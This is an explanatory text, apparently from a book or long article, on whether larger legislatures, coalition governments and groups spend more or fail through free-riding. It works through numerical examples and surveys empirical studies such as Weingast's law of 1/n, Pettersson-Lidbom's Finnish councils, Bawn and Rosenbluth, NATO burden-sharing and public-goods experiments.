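Ana can't solve this by cutting back alone. If she goes from 8 units to 4, she loses 16 in value and saves only 8, while Bo and Cem save 8 each without giving anything up.

The same reasoning works for any number of members $n$. If a project is worth $b(x)$ and costs $c$ per unit, each member chooses the size at which

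$$b'(x) = \frac{c}{n}$$

The left side is the value of one more unit, which falls as the project grows. The right side is the member's share of the cost, which falls as members join. Adding members therefore leads to larger projects. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) derived this result, now known as the law of 1/n, in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* for legislators who represent separate districts and pay for local projects out of general taxes.

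The effect of adding members shrinks quickly as a body grows. In the farm example, going from one owner to three doubles the size of each improvement, but going from 17 to 21 increases it by less than 1%.

The original model also includes a political motive for waste. Its legislators count government spending on local firms as a benefit to the district, as Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2021) explain in the supplementary materials to their review of this research. Suppose each unit costs 6, of which 2 goes to local firms. A legislator whose district pays the whole bill would then choose 6 units instead of 4, and three who split the bill would choose 10 each instead of 8.

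David Primo and James Snyder showed in 2008 that the law can also reverse, so that more districts spend less in total, depending on how districts share costs and how far the benefits spread. For example, suppose each unit of a project costs 6, and each of three districts pays 4 of that itself and shares only the other 2. They choose 5⅓ units each, or 16 in total. If we split every district in half, so that half as many people benefit from each project, the six new districts choose 1⅓ units each, or 8 in total. Spending falls by half because each district still pays most of the cost of its project, but fewer of its people benefit.

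### Why members approve each other's projects

Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, points out that a member who asks the group to pay for a single project will usually lose the vote. If Ana asks the farm to buy her 4 units of drains, Bo and Cem would each pay 8 and get nothing, so they refuse even though the drains are worth more than they cost.

Ana can get her drains by logrolling, or trading votes. She votes for Bo's fences and he votes for her drains. With 4 units each, the bill is 48, so Ana and Bo each gain 16 and Cem loses 16. The trade lets two worthwhile projects pass that would have failed separately. But Ana and Bo each gain 18 if they choose 6 units each, while Cem loses 24. The extra units add 8 to Cem's loss and only 4 to Ana and Bo's combined gain.

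Riker's size principle implies that Ana and Bo would leave Cem out. But an owner who doesn't know in advance who will be left out may prefer a rule that gives everybody a project. If every project has 4 units and each pair is equally likely to form, an owner gains 5.3 on average. If all three projects pass, each owner gains 8 for certain. Shepsle had defended Riker's principle, but he and Weingast later used this kind of argument to explain why legislators might adopt a norm of universalism, under which they all support each other's projects.

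The law of 1/n also assumes that each legislator decides how large his or her own project will be. The six owners in the table would all be better off rejecting the whole package. They would approve it only if they voted on each improvement separately, or if each expected the others' improvements to pass anyway. Baqir (2002) notes in *Districting and Government Overspending* that critics found the theory less convincing because it lacked a clear voting procedure.

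Later models have such a procedure and still predict overspending. *The Law of k/n* (Chen and Malhotra, 2007) extends Baron and Ferejohn's model of legislative bargaining to two chambers. In this version, districts left out of the deal still pay their share of the bill. Total spending is higher than would be best for the population as a whole whenever a spending bill passes and the upper chamber has more than two members.

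### Evidence from American cities and states

Legislators seem to use shared money to please their own districts. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, a study of seven US states, found that legislators brought home less state money when term limits stopped them from running again. The drop was smaller in states with many districts, as the theory predicts. If the farm's owners cared half as much about their improvements, a group of three would cut back from 8 units to 6, but a group of six would cut back only from 9 to 8, because each owner pays a smaller share of the cost.

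Baqir tested whether larger legislatures do spend more by comparing American cities around 1990, allowing for population and other likely influences on spending. In the average city, which had seven council districts, one more district was associated with 1.6% more spending per person. In the farm example, going from seven owners to eight enlarges each improvement by 1.2%, so the size of the effect Baqir found is at least plausible.

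The link disappeared in cities with strong mayors, particularly mayors who could veto the council's decisions. This fits the theory, because a mayor answers to the whole city and so has reason to consider the full cost of spending. But Baqir also found the link in cities where every councillor represents the entire city. The theory predicts no effect there, because these councillors have no district to favour. They may favour particular groups of voters instead, or some other factor may lead the same cities to have both large councils and large budgets.

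Most American states have two legislative chambers. In early studies, states with larger upper chambers spent more, but larger lower chambers made no difference or were even associated with lower spending. Chen and Malhotra explain this puzzle with their "law of k/n", where $n$ is the number of upper-chamber seats and $k$ is the number of lower-chamber seats for each of them. Lower-chamber districts usually lie inside upper-chamber districts. If legislators can direct money only to the larger district, a lower-chamber member has to share any project with the other lower-chamber districts inside it.

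Suppose preparing a bill costs a legislator the equivalent of $3, and the bill brings $10 to an upper-chamber district. If that district contains two lower-chamber districts, each gets $5 and the bill is worth preparing. If it contains five, each gets only $2 and the legislator doesn't prepare it. Spending should therefore rise with $n$ and fall with $k$.

In data from 1992 to 2004, each additional upper-chamber seat was associated with $5.14 more state spending per person, and each additional lower-chamber seat per upper-chamber seat with $39.28 less. Average spending was about $4,200 per person, so both effects are small. This is also a fairly weak test, because Chen and Malhotra designed the model to explain a pattern that researchers had already found in the states. If legislators could direct money to lower-chamber districts, the model would predict that spending rises with $k$ as well.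 The evidence that they can't comes from informal interviews with the offices of 26 legislators in Missouri and Iowa.

### Towns on either side of a threshold

Nobody assigns council sizes at random, which weakens all these comparisons. A city with many public services may need more councillors to oversee them, and voters who like active government may want both a large council and a large budget.

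Pettersson-Lidbom (2011), in *Does the Size of the Legislature Affect the Size of Government?*, avoided this problem by studying Finland, where national law sets the size of local councils by population. A municipality with 2,000 inhabitants must have 17 councillors, and one with 2,001 must have 21. The number rises again above 4,000, 8,000 and several higher thresholds. Whether a municipality has 1,990 or 2,010 inhabitants is largely a matter of chance, so municipalities just below and just above a threshold should be alike except in council size. If their spending differs sharply, council size is the likely cause. This method is called regression discontinuity.

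The method can give misleading results if towns can influence their own population count, or if other rules change at the same threshold. Many countries, for example, also use population thresholds to set mayors' salaries. Neither problem seems serious in Finland, where the central government keeps the population records and all municipalities have the same responsibilities.

A bigger difficulty is that few municipalities are close to a threshold. Over seven elections, Pettersson-Lidbom found only 14 cases up to 1% below the 2,000 threshold and 9 up to 1% above it. He therefore combined all the thresholds and followed 391 municipalities from 1977 to 2002, comparing each one with itself before and after the law changed the size of its council, which happened 123 times in total. He also allowed for the gradual effect of population on spending, so the results depend partly on whether he modeled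 that effect correctly.

An ordinary comparison of the Finnish municipalities agreed with Baqir's findings: a 10% larger council went with about 1.6% more spending per person, after allowing for income, age and population. But under the threshold method, a 10% larger council reduced spending by 0.8% to 0.9%. At that rate, going from 17 councillors to 21 would cut spending by a little under 2%. The estimates were similar for councils that grew and councils that shrank, and spending didn't change in the years before a council changed size.

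The Swedish data add very little evidence, although Pettersson-Lidbom found negative estimates there too and considers them further support. Swedish law sets only a minimum council size, which forced just 20 municipalities to change theirs. With so few cases, the estimates are compatible with either a large increase or a large decrease in spending.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire and colleagues, 2022) pooled the results of thirty articles and found no reliable overall effect for any of the seven combinations of measures it examined. The most common combination was the size of the lower or only chamber and spending per person, for which the average effect was almost exactly zero. But individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so larger legislatures may well spend more in some places and less in others.

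They found moderate support for the law of 1/n in upper houses and single-chamber legislatures. Studies that followed the same places over time or used regression discontinuity tended to produce lower estimates than simple comparisons, and all four regression discontinuity studies found that larger legislatures spent less.

The four studies that used the strongest method have not refuted the theory, because none of them examined the kind of legislature it describes. Freire and colleagues list the settings, which were all local councils outside the United States without the winner-takes-all district elections that Weingast and colleagues had in mind. In Finland, each councillor represents the whole municipality, so Pettersson-Lidbom himself expects little or no common-pool problem there.

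The setting can't explain everything, though, because in Finland one method gave a positive result and the other a negative result for the same municipalities. This is good evidence that simple comparisons can be badly biased, and it makes Baqir's finding less convincing, especially for cities without council districts.

Regression discontinuity studies also have conflicting results. Peter Egger and Marko Köthenbürger used population thresholds in Germany and found that larger councils spend more, according to Lewis (2018) in *Legislature Size, Local Government Spending and Public Service Access in Indonesia*. Freire and colleagues did not include Egger and Köthenbürger's study. Holzmann and Zaddach (2018), in *Legend of the Pork Barrel?*, used the same method on German municipalities whose councillors represent the whole town, and found that council size had only a very small effect.

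### Do more councillors keep officials in check?

If larger councils really do spend less, something must outweigh any common-pool problem. Pettersson-Lidbom suggests that it is better monitoring. Finnish and Swedish councillors mostly have other jobs and must leave many decisions to officials. If the officials want larger budgets, as Niskanen originally assumed, extra councillors can save money by watching them more closely.

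Pettersson-Lidbom tested this by comparing kinds of spending. Officials have most influence over day-to-day operations and staffing, while favours to voters are more likely to be buildings and roads. In Finland, larger councils had lower operating expenditure and fewer public employees per person, but council size had no clear effect on capital expenditure. This is roughly what better monitoring would produce. However, the capital expenditure estimates are so imprecise that such spending could have fallen by twice as much as total spending, or risen substantially. The explanation remains a reasonable guess, because nobody measured how closely councillors watched officials. It also assumes that officials want larger budgets, and there is little evidence elsewhere that they do.

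Larger bodies may also spend less because they find it harder to agree. *The Law of 1/n Revisited* (Crowley 2019) presents a model in which large joint bills that contain something for everyone are hard to pass. In this model, spending no longer rises steadily with the number of members. A body could be large enough to have a serious common-pool problem and still spend little because putting together a bill takes so much work.

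*Legislature size and welfare*, a study of Brazilian city councils, suggests that extra councillors can affect what a city achieves as well as what it spends. It used changes in council size between 2005 and 2008 that the cities had not chosen. Adding a councillor raised primary school enrolment and reduced infant mortality, but did not improve the quality of education or preventive health care. The improvements came in services that voters notice and for which politicians can easily take credit. Councillors seeking re-election would have had reason to push for these improvements whether or not they supervised officials more closely.

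## Do coalition governments spend more than single-party governments?

Coalition governments may face a common-pool problem, because ministers from rival parties share one budget and then compete for votes at the next election. In 1989 the economists Nouriel Roubini and Jeffrey Sachs argued that industrial democracies run larger deficits when no party has a majority. Ehrlich, Kay and Thapar (2025), in *Public Debt Levels and Real Interest Rates*, quote two of their estimates. In one, a minority government's annual deficit, as a share of national income, is 1.5 percentage points larger than a majority government's. In the other, which uses a different sample and method, the effect is about 1 point.

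Roubini and Sachs compared coalition partners to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where everybody would gain from cooperating but each player does better by refusing. Suppose two parties need to save 6 billion euros. One party's voters care about schools and the other's care about the army. A party loses 1 point of support for every billion cut from its own programme, but both parties gain 0.6 points for every billion saved anywhere, because it keeps taxes down. If each cuts 3 billion, both lose 3 points and gain 3.6. But each would rather leave the cutting to the other, since it loses 1 point and gains only 0.6 for every billion it cuts itself. A single party with both kinds of voters would lose 1 point but gain 1.2 for every billion, so it would make the cuts.

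Later studies of deficits conflict, partly because their results depend on how researchers classify governments. Some found slightly smaller deficits under supposedly weak governments. In *Political fragmentation, fiscal deficits and political institutionalisation*, Elgie and McMenamin (2008) reproduced the link between divided politics and deficits among OECD members, which are mostly rich countries. The link disappeared when they added ten non-member countries. They suggest that political divisions affect deficits more in well-established democracies.

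### The same voters with more parties

A deficit can come from low taxes as well as high spending, so it is only indirect evidence of overspending. Bawn and Rosenbluth (2006), in *Short versus Long Coalitions*, studied spending directly. They point out that every majority government represents a coalition of social groups, which may share one large party or vote for several small parties that govern together after the election. They argue that the second arrangement leads to more spending, even if the same groups are in power.

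They illustrate this with five groups of equal size, each of which wants a project of its own, such as farm subsidies or student grants. With their numbers scaled up to avoid fractions, a project of size $x$ is worth $12x$ to its group and costs $x^2$, and all five groups share the cost equally. A party that represents $k$ of the groups takes account of only $k$ fifths of the cost. It therefore chooses the size at which

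$$12 = \frac{k}{5} \times 2x, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{30}{k}$$

Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 are in power and the other two get nothing.

| Parties in government | Size of the three projects | Total cost | Net gain to groups 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party for all three groups | 10, 10, 10 | 300 | 60, 60, 60 |
| One party for groups 1 and 2, another for group 3 | 15, 15, 30 | 1,350 | −90, −90, 90 |
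| A party for each group | 30, 30, 30 | 2,700 | −180, −180, −180 |

Even the single party overspends, because it ignores what groups 4 and 5 pay. If it cared about everybody's costs, it would choose projects of size 6. But three small parties spend nine times as much as the single party, and all three groups end up worse off than if the government had built nothing.

The second row suggests why large parties may still split. If the other two groups stay together, Group 3 gains 90 with its own party, compared with 60 inside the large party. Where only the leading candidate in each district wins a seat, small parties rarely get into government, so groups have little reason to split, though they have more under proportional representation.

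This argument assumes that each party decides the size of its own group's project, perhaps because it runs the relevant ministry, and that its voters judge it mainly on that project. The example also leaves out parties that mainly want a smaller state. Bawn and Rosenbluth mention Germany's Free Democrats as a possible case.

Bawn and Rosenbluth tested the prediction in 17 West European countries between 1970 and 1998. The average number of governing parties ranged from one in Britain, Greece and Spain to more than four in Belgium. Each additional party in government was associated with an increase in public spending of almost half a percentage point of gross domestic product (GDP), compared with average spending of about 46% of GDP. This estimate accounts for economic conditions, the previous year's spending and lasting differences between countries. The number of parties in parliament made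 little difference once they accounted for the number in government. This fits their theory, because opposition parties don't run ministries, and it counts against the idea that all parties in parliament vote for one another's projects.

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (2003) trace higher spending to electoral rules in *How Do Electoral Rules Shape Party Structures, Government Coalitions, and Economic Policies?* In data from up to 50 democracies, proportional elections produced more parties, which led to more coalitions and higher spending. In their model, each coalition partner sets spending on its own voters without the others' consent. The overspending therefore depends on how coalitions make budgets, and a partner with a veto could prevent it.

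### When the budget has to be cut

Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010), in *Public Spending, Public Deficits and Government Coalitions*, assume the opposite, that every partner can veto changes to the overall budget. Each extra partner tends to shrink the winset, the set of budgets that all partners prefer to the current one, so the coalition has trouble raising or cutting spending.

If a government has to make cuts, both theories predict that a coalition will cut less than a single party would. In the common-pool theory, each party protects its own programmes and hopes the others will make the savings. In the veto theory, the partners may all accept that cuts are necessary but disagree about where to make them, so spending stays as it was. The predictions differ only when there is money to spare. The common-pool theory then predicts that a coalition will increase spending by more than a single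 party would, while the veto theory predicts a smaller increase.

Blais and colleagues examined 32 parliamentary democracies, mostly between 1972 and 2000. They measured central government spending without interest payments or the military, and used the previous year's deficit or surplus as a sign of whether the government was under pressure to cut. Their estimates imply the following levels of spending, as a percentage of GDP:

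| Previous year's budget | One party | Two parties | Four parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit of 23.3% of GDP | 26.8 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| Deficit of 7.7% | 30.0 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| Deficit of 2.9% | 31.0 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Surplus of 6.8% | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.3 |

Single-party governments adjust their spending to their finances, while four-party coalitions spend almost the same amount regardless. Coalitions spend more than single-party governments after a deficit above about 1.4% of GDP, and less otherwise. The first row shows the largest deficit in the data, so it is weak evidence about normal politics. After an average deficit, 2.9% of GDP, four-party coalitions spend only 0.4 points more than single-party governments.

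This could explain Bawn and Rosenbluth's result without a common-pool problem. About 70% of their observations came from deficit years, when both theories predict higher spending under coalitions. Bawn's earlier study of German budgets also fits the veto theory.

However, the result is weaker for the OECD countries alone, which most resemble Bawn and Rosenbluth's sample. In these countries, the number of parties no longer had a statistically significant effect on how strongly spending responded to a deficit or surplus. The ideological distance between the parties still had a significant effect, as Tsebelis would expect.

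### Elections that one party barely won or lost

Coalitions don't arise at random, which weakens all these comparisons. A recession can widen the deficit and also cost the ruling party its majority, so deficits and coalitions may appear together even if neither causes the other. To avoid this problem, researchers look for something that makes coalitions more likely but has no other connection with the budget. In *Coalition Governments, Cabinet Size, and the Common Pool Problem*, Baskaran used a feature of electoral law in Germany's 16 states. Others have used another form of regression discontinuity, based on close elections where a few votes determine whether the largest party gets more than half the seats.

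Ehrlich and colleagues applied the method to 336 national elections in 26 countries between 1950 and 2015. When the largest party barely won a majority, public debt after five years was 17 percentage points of GDP lower than when it barely missed one. That is more than 3 points a year, over twice the larger of Roubini and Sachs's estimates. But the standard error is 9 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The study also had too little data on taxes and spending to tell which caused the difference.

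In Spanish towns between 2003 and 2010, councils where one party had a narrow majority didn't spend less than those where the leading party had narrowly missed one, and may have spent slightly more. They still ran larger primary surpluses (revenue minus all spending except interest) because they raised about 3.5% more revenue per person, with no clear difference in grants from higher levels of government. The difference in surpluses was about 1.5% of revenue, which is large compared with an average surplus of 2.2%. Coalition partners may be especially reluctant to take the blame for a tax increase.

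In some of the towns without a majority, one party governed alone but needed other parties' votes to pass a budget. The results therefore show the effect of sharing control over the budget, whether or not the parties also share office.

Bernard (2017), in *Political Fragmentation and Fiscal Policy*, studied 604 municipalities in the German state of Baden-Württemberg between 1994 and 2014. Coalitions did not raise tax rates. They spent slightly less in total, mostly because they spent less on administration and materials, but this result depended on the statistical method. Spending on staff and investment did not clearly differ.

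Bernard also describes studies of close local elections elsewhere. Jaakko Meriläinen found higher spending under coalitions in Finland. Ronny Freier and Christian Odendahl found lower spending in Bavaria. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Sebastian Garmann first found that coalitions spent more on staff. He then found lower overall spending under coalitions when he used a different method and a shorter period that avoided a major reform of local government.

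| Place | Spending under coalitions | Taxes under coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Higher | Unclear |
| Bavaria | Lower | Lower property tax rates |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, later study | Lower | Lower revenue |
| Baden-Württemberg | Perhaps slightly lower | No increase |
| Spain | No clear difference | Lower revenue |

None of these studies clearly found higher taxes under coalitions, and three found lower ones. This is more consistent than the evidence on spending.

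Coalitions might spend less because rival parties watch each other, or because two parties can supervise officials more closely than one. Freier and Odendahl suggest another reason, which applies when projects come in fixed sizes. Suppose a town has 12 million euros to spend. One coalition partner wants a swimming pool for 8 million, and the other wants a library for 7 million. Neither will agree to the other's project without its own, and the town can't afford both, so it builds nothing, whereas the first party would have built the pool if it governed alone.

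National coalitions may behave differently from local ones. German municipalities have to balance their budgets every year, which makes it harder for coalition partners to avoid a choice by borrowing. Spanish towns had no such rule during the period studied, but national governments have usually had even more freedom to borrow. The local studies are better evidence about cause and effect, but they don't refute the finding that national coalitions run up more debt.

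### Contracts, finance ministers and unequal partners

In the five-group example, the three small parties would all gain from a contract limiting each project to 10, the size a single party would choose. Each group would then gain 60 instead of losing 180. But if one party broke the contract by raising its project to 30, its group would gain 140 and the other two would lose 100 each. No court is likely to enforce such a contract, so the partners need some other way to hold each other to it.

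Mark Hallerberg, Rolf Strauch and Jürgen von Hagen distinguish two ways for governments to control their ministers' spending. A government can give its finance minister power over the other ministers' spending, or it can negotiate spending limits at the start of its term. The first works best when one party governs alone. In a coalition, the other parties may suspect that the finance minister will cut their programmes and spare those of the minister's own party. Coalitions therefore tend to rely on negotiated limits.

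Legal rules can support these limits, for example by capping the total budget or requiring anyone who proposes extra spending to propose an equal saving. Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg found that such rules in Western Europe weaken the link between the number of governing parties and spending, and may eliminate it. Ylisalo (2019), in *Not always on an equal footing*, notes that governments have some discretion over how they interpret and obey these rules. A rule may therefore work best when the governing parties already want to control spending.

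Written coalition agreements have had less consistent effects. In the 17 countries Bawn and Rosenbluth studied, a comprehensive agreement did not generally weaken the link between the number of parties and spending. Where the prime minister could not control the cabinet's agenda, extra parties increased spending if there was no comprehensive agreement, but had no clear effect if there was one. In those cases the agreements seem to have worked as contracts that limited spending, although the difference between having one and not was mostly not statistically significant.

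Where the prime minister did control the agenda, each extra party was associated with roughly four times as much additional spending with a comprehensive agreement as without one. Small partners may doubt that a powerful prime minister will interpret the agreement fairly, and so demand money for their own voters. The fourfold estimate relies on only 51 annual observations.

In Denmark, for example, Poul Nyrup Rasmussen became prime minister in 1993, leading a four-party coalition with a comprehensive agreement. His government expanded the budget to fight unemployment and added concessions to the coalition's smaller parties. Spending was lower under his later two-party governments, though the economy had also improved by then.

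Ylisalo examined whether the effect also depends on how evenly the parties share power. A party with much more power than its partners can refuse their demands, so an extra weak partner shouldn't add much to spending. Ylisalo measured each party's power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which Aumann used for coalition leaders. The data cover 30 European countries up to 2012, starting in the mid-1980s for most of Western Europe and in the 1990s for most newer EU members.

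Ylisalo also expected corruption to matter, because voters have little reason to believe promises about large public programmes when officials are corrupt or biased. Parties may instead compete by offering favours to small groups, which pay almost none of the cost.

Across all 30 countries, the number of governing parties had no clear effect on spending. It increased spending only where the partners were about equally powerful and the public sector was relatively corrupt or biased. In the most extreme cases, each additional party added nearly 1% of GDP to spending. Few governments met both conditions, and the result depends heavily on post-communist countries, since Ylisalo found no such effect in the other 19. Bawn and Rosenbluth's data included the 1970s and ended in 1998, so their estimate may fit that period better than the present.

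More recent evidence suggests that timing also matters. In *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026) used quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 and found that EU governments increase spending around regular elections but not early ones. Coalitions increased some kinds of spending at other times but held back part of it during election periods. Coalitions may scrutinize spending more closely than single parties do.

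### Whether a larger budget means more power

A larger budget doesn't always bring more external power. When coalition ministers each protect an existing programme, they may spend a lot but leave the cabinet no money for anything new. Tax revenue is a somewhat better measure because it shows how much the state takes from people outside the government. By that measure, the single-party majorities in Spain gained more power than the coalitions, even though the single-party budgets looked more disciplined.

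Borrowing gives a government money now in exchange for part of its future income. Ehrlich and colleagues found that real (after-inflation) interest rates were about 1 percentage point higher after the largest party narrowly missed a majority. Suppose a country owes 77% of GDP at a real rate of 3%, instead of 60% at 2%. Its annual interest cost will rise from 1.2% of GDP to 2.3% once it has refinanced all its debt. Borrowing can still increase the country's power if it pays for something lasting, such as a port or an army. But if it only postpones a tax increase, the government controls no more resources now and has less to spend later.

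Tarsney's idea of power as the range of things an agent can bring about suggests comparing governments' control over spending as well as the size of their budgets. Blais and colleagues estimate that a four-party coalition has a larger budget than a single-party government when money is short, but the single-party government seems to have more control over how much it spends.

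## Does free-riding keep groups from gaining power?

Unlike governments, which can collect taxes, most alliances, lobbies and clubs can't force their members to contribute, so they may fail to gain power that every member wants them to have. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

### A gain that nobody will pay for

Suppose five farms in a valley could win control of a river by taking the next valley to court. Winning would be worth €10,000 to each farm, and the lawsuit would cost €30,000. Together the farms would gain €20,000, but a farm that paid for the lawsuit alone would lose €20,000, because it couldn't stop the others from using the water.

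Each farm could pay 6 and end up 4 better off. But a farm that expects the other four to go ahead anyway does better by refusing, since it then gains 10 without paying. Enjoying a group's gains without contributing to their cost is called free-riding, and if every farm tries it, nobody sues. A farm has a good reason to pay if it knows the lawsuit won't go ahead without its 6, but in a large group, one member's share rarely decides whether the group can act.

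Now suppose one of the five has a vineyard and values victory at 35. It will pay the whole 30 and gain 5, while the other four gain 10 each. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. A group can therefore act without cooperation if one member wants the result badly enough.

Other groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Suppose the farms form an association whose crop insurance saves each member 7, and the association adds 6 to its fee to pay for the lawsuit. A farm that stays out saves 6 but loses 7, so it joins. This works only if no rival insurer offers the same policy without the extra fee. Trade unions have often used a stronger incentive by making membership a condition of employment.

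Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had already argued that if a tariff takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one manufacturer, the manufacturer will fight hard for it and the others will barely resist. Free-riding can therefore help a small group gain power by weakening opposition from the larger group that loses.

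### When larger groups do better

Olson's claim about size holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, model groups that compete for a prize. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each member decides separately how much effort to put in.

The result depends on whether the winners have to divide the prize and on how quickly effort becomes costly. Money for a lobbying campaign may cost about the same per euro however much a donor gives. Time is different, since volunteering one evening a week is easy but a fifth evening may be very hard to spare. In their model, a group of eight that competes with a group of two has the following chances of winning:

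| If a member's effort doubles, its cost | Winners divide the prize | Every winner enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 20% | 50% |
| Rises fourfold | 50% | 67% |
| Rises eightfold | 61% | 72% |

Only the 20% in the first row fits Olson's claim. When effort gets much harder the more each person does, eight people who each do a little can achieve more than two who each do a lot.

Although the larger group wins more often, its members aren't better off. If the winners divide a prize of 16, each member of the group of two gets 8 and each member of the group of eight gets 2. Esteban and Ray prove that when groups compete for a prize that the winners must divide among themselves, members of larger groups always gain less on average.

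A large group is also more likely to include someone like the vineyard owner. If one person in twenty cares enough to pay the whole cost, a group of five has a 23% chance of including such a person, and a group of fifty has a 92% chance. Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that larger groups should therefore act more often when the cost doesn't rise with the number of people who benefit. For example, a lawsuit over a river costs about the same for five farms as for fifty.

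Experiments also count against Olson on this point. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of laboratory research, describes one in which a group of three competed with a group of five for a prize of 150, to be divided equally among the winners. Theory predicted that each member of the smaller group would contribute 7.8 and each member of the larger group 2.8, which would give the smaller group a 63% chance of winning. But the larger group won more often. Sheremeta reports the same result in every experiment on group size he found, although most of these groups had only a few members.

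### Armies that allies share

Military alliances provide the best-known test of Olson's theory outside the laboratory. If an alliance deters an enemy from attacking, every member is safer, including those that spent nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis.

Suppose a unit of defence costs 9. When there are already $D$ units, one more is worth $20 - D$ to Big Atlantis and half as much to Little Atlantis. Separately, Big Atlantis would buy 11 units and Little Atlantis 2. If they form an alliance and share the protection, Big Atlantis still buys 11, but Little Atlantis buys none because another unit is worth only 4.5 to it. The alliance therefore has 11 units, compared with 13 when the countries were separate, and Big Atlantis pays for all of them. Together, the two countries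 would be best off with 14 units, where another unit is worth 6 to Big Atlantis and 3 to Little Atlantis, which add up to its cost.

Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected larger allies to spend a greater share of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national income, Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the fourteen NATO members in their data, the rank correlation between national income and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

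The most obvious exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. Portugal was fighting to keep its colony in Angola, so it had its own reasons for a large army. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that such private aims reduce free-riding, and that an alliance whose members distrust each other may have larger forces, though it will have more trouble coordinating them.

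Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, explain the American figure in a similar way. A superpower with global interests would probably spend more of its income on defence than Denmark even if no ally free-rode. They therefore studied how each ally's military spending responded to changes in American and Soviet spending between 1956 and 1988, and counted a country as a free-rider if it responded less than one for one.

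By that standard, the vast majority of the smaller allies were free-riders, but the smallest were no worse than the rest. Free-riding was less common near the Soviet bloc and increased with distance from Moscow, once Portugal was excluded. The standard is strict, since an ally that matched 80% of every increase would still count as a free-rider.

In *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024) estimate that if all the other members permanently raise their military spending by 1%, a typical member reduces its own by about 0.02% at first and by 0.21% to 0.31% over fifteen years. Free-riding thus cancels some of the alliance's extra strength, but much less than in the story of Big and Little Atlantis.

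Researchers still disagree about whether small countries free-ride more than large ones. *NATO at 70* (Kim and Sandler, 2020) finds that small, poor allies exploited large, rich ones between 2011 and 2017, but this finding relies on a correlation between national income and defence shares and is open to Plümper and Neumayer's objection. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) examines 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and finds little evidence that economically small members free-ride.

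Measuring only military spending also leaves out other contributions. Kim and Sandler's *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020* (2024) adds foreign aid and UN peacekeeping, which may also make allies safer. Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999-2010* used a similarly broad measure and found that poorer allies exploited richer ones only from 2004.

A serious threat can outweigh the temptation to free-ride. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States renewed its commitment to defend Europe, which should have made it easier for European allies to spend less on defense. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted that many of them raised their spending instead. Latvia's cabinet, for example, approved an increase from 2.2% to 2.5% of GDP. Olson and Zeckhauser had expected something like this in times of exceptional danger. They observed that Britain kept up its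 war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces joined the war.

### Games with and without punishment

Spending by allies reflects geography, history and domestic politics as well as free-riding. Experimenters can remove most of these influences. In a typical public-goods game, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide separately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. If everybody contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

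In a public goods game, a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". But people usually contribute 40% to 60% of their tokens in the first round, though contributions tend to fall as the game continues, partly because generous players get tired of supporting the others.

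Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. Many players punished free-riders, although selfish players would leave this to others, since punishing costs the punisher money and benefits the whole group. In groups that changed every round, average contributions were 19% without punishment and 58% with it. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose close to the maximum with punishment.

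Punishment doesn't work everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter repeated the experiment in sixteen cities. In some of them, players also punished people who had contributed generously, and allowing punishment did little to increase cooperation.

### Contests between groups

In a public-goods game, nobody outside the group loses when its members cooperate, so experimenters study conflict by letting two groups compete for a prize. Suppose each group has four members, every member of the winning group receives 1,000 points, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of everything both groups spend. Selfish members would spend a total of 250 points per group, as much as each of two individuals would spend competing alone. If each group acted as a single agent and maximized its members' total earnings, it would spend 1,000. Free-riding should therefore cut spending on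 the conflict by three quarters.

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) tested this kind of contest in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*. Groups spent substantially more than individuals, and both spent more than theory predicts. Sheremeta puts the spending of groups in such experiments at up to five times the prediction. When Abbink and colleagues let members punish each other, it reached up to nine times the prediction. With a prize of 1,000 points per winner, and two groups that spend equally, the results would be as follows:

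| Each group's behaviour | Spending per group | Average gain per group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group fights | 0 | 2,000 |
| Selfish members | 250 | 1,750 |
| Perfectly united groups | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Five times the prediction | 1,250 | 750 |
| Nine times the prediction, with punishment | 2,250 | −250 |

Punishment solved the free-rider problem so thoroughly that members spent too much, and both groups would have been better off without a prize to fight over. Free-riding hurts a group when only its own members do it, but everybody saves money when members of both groups do.

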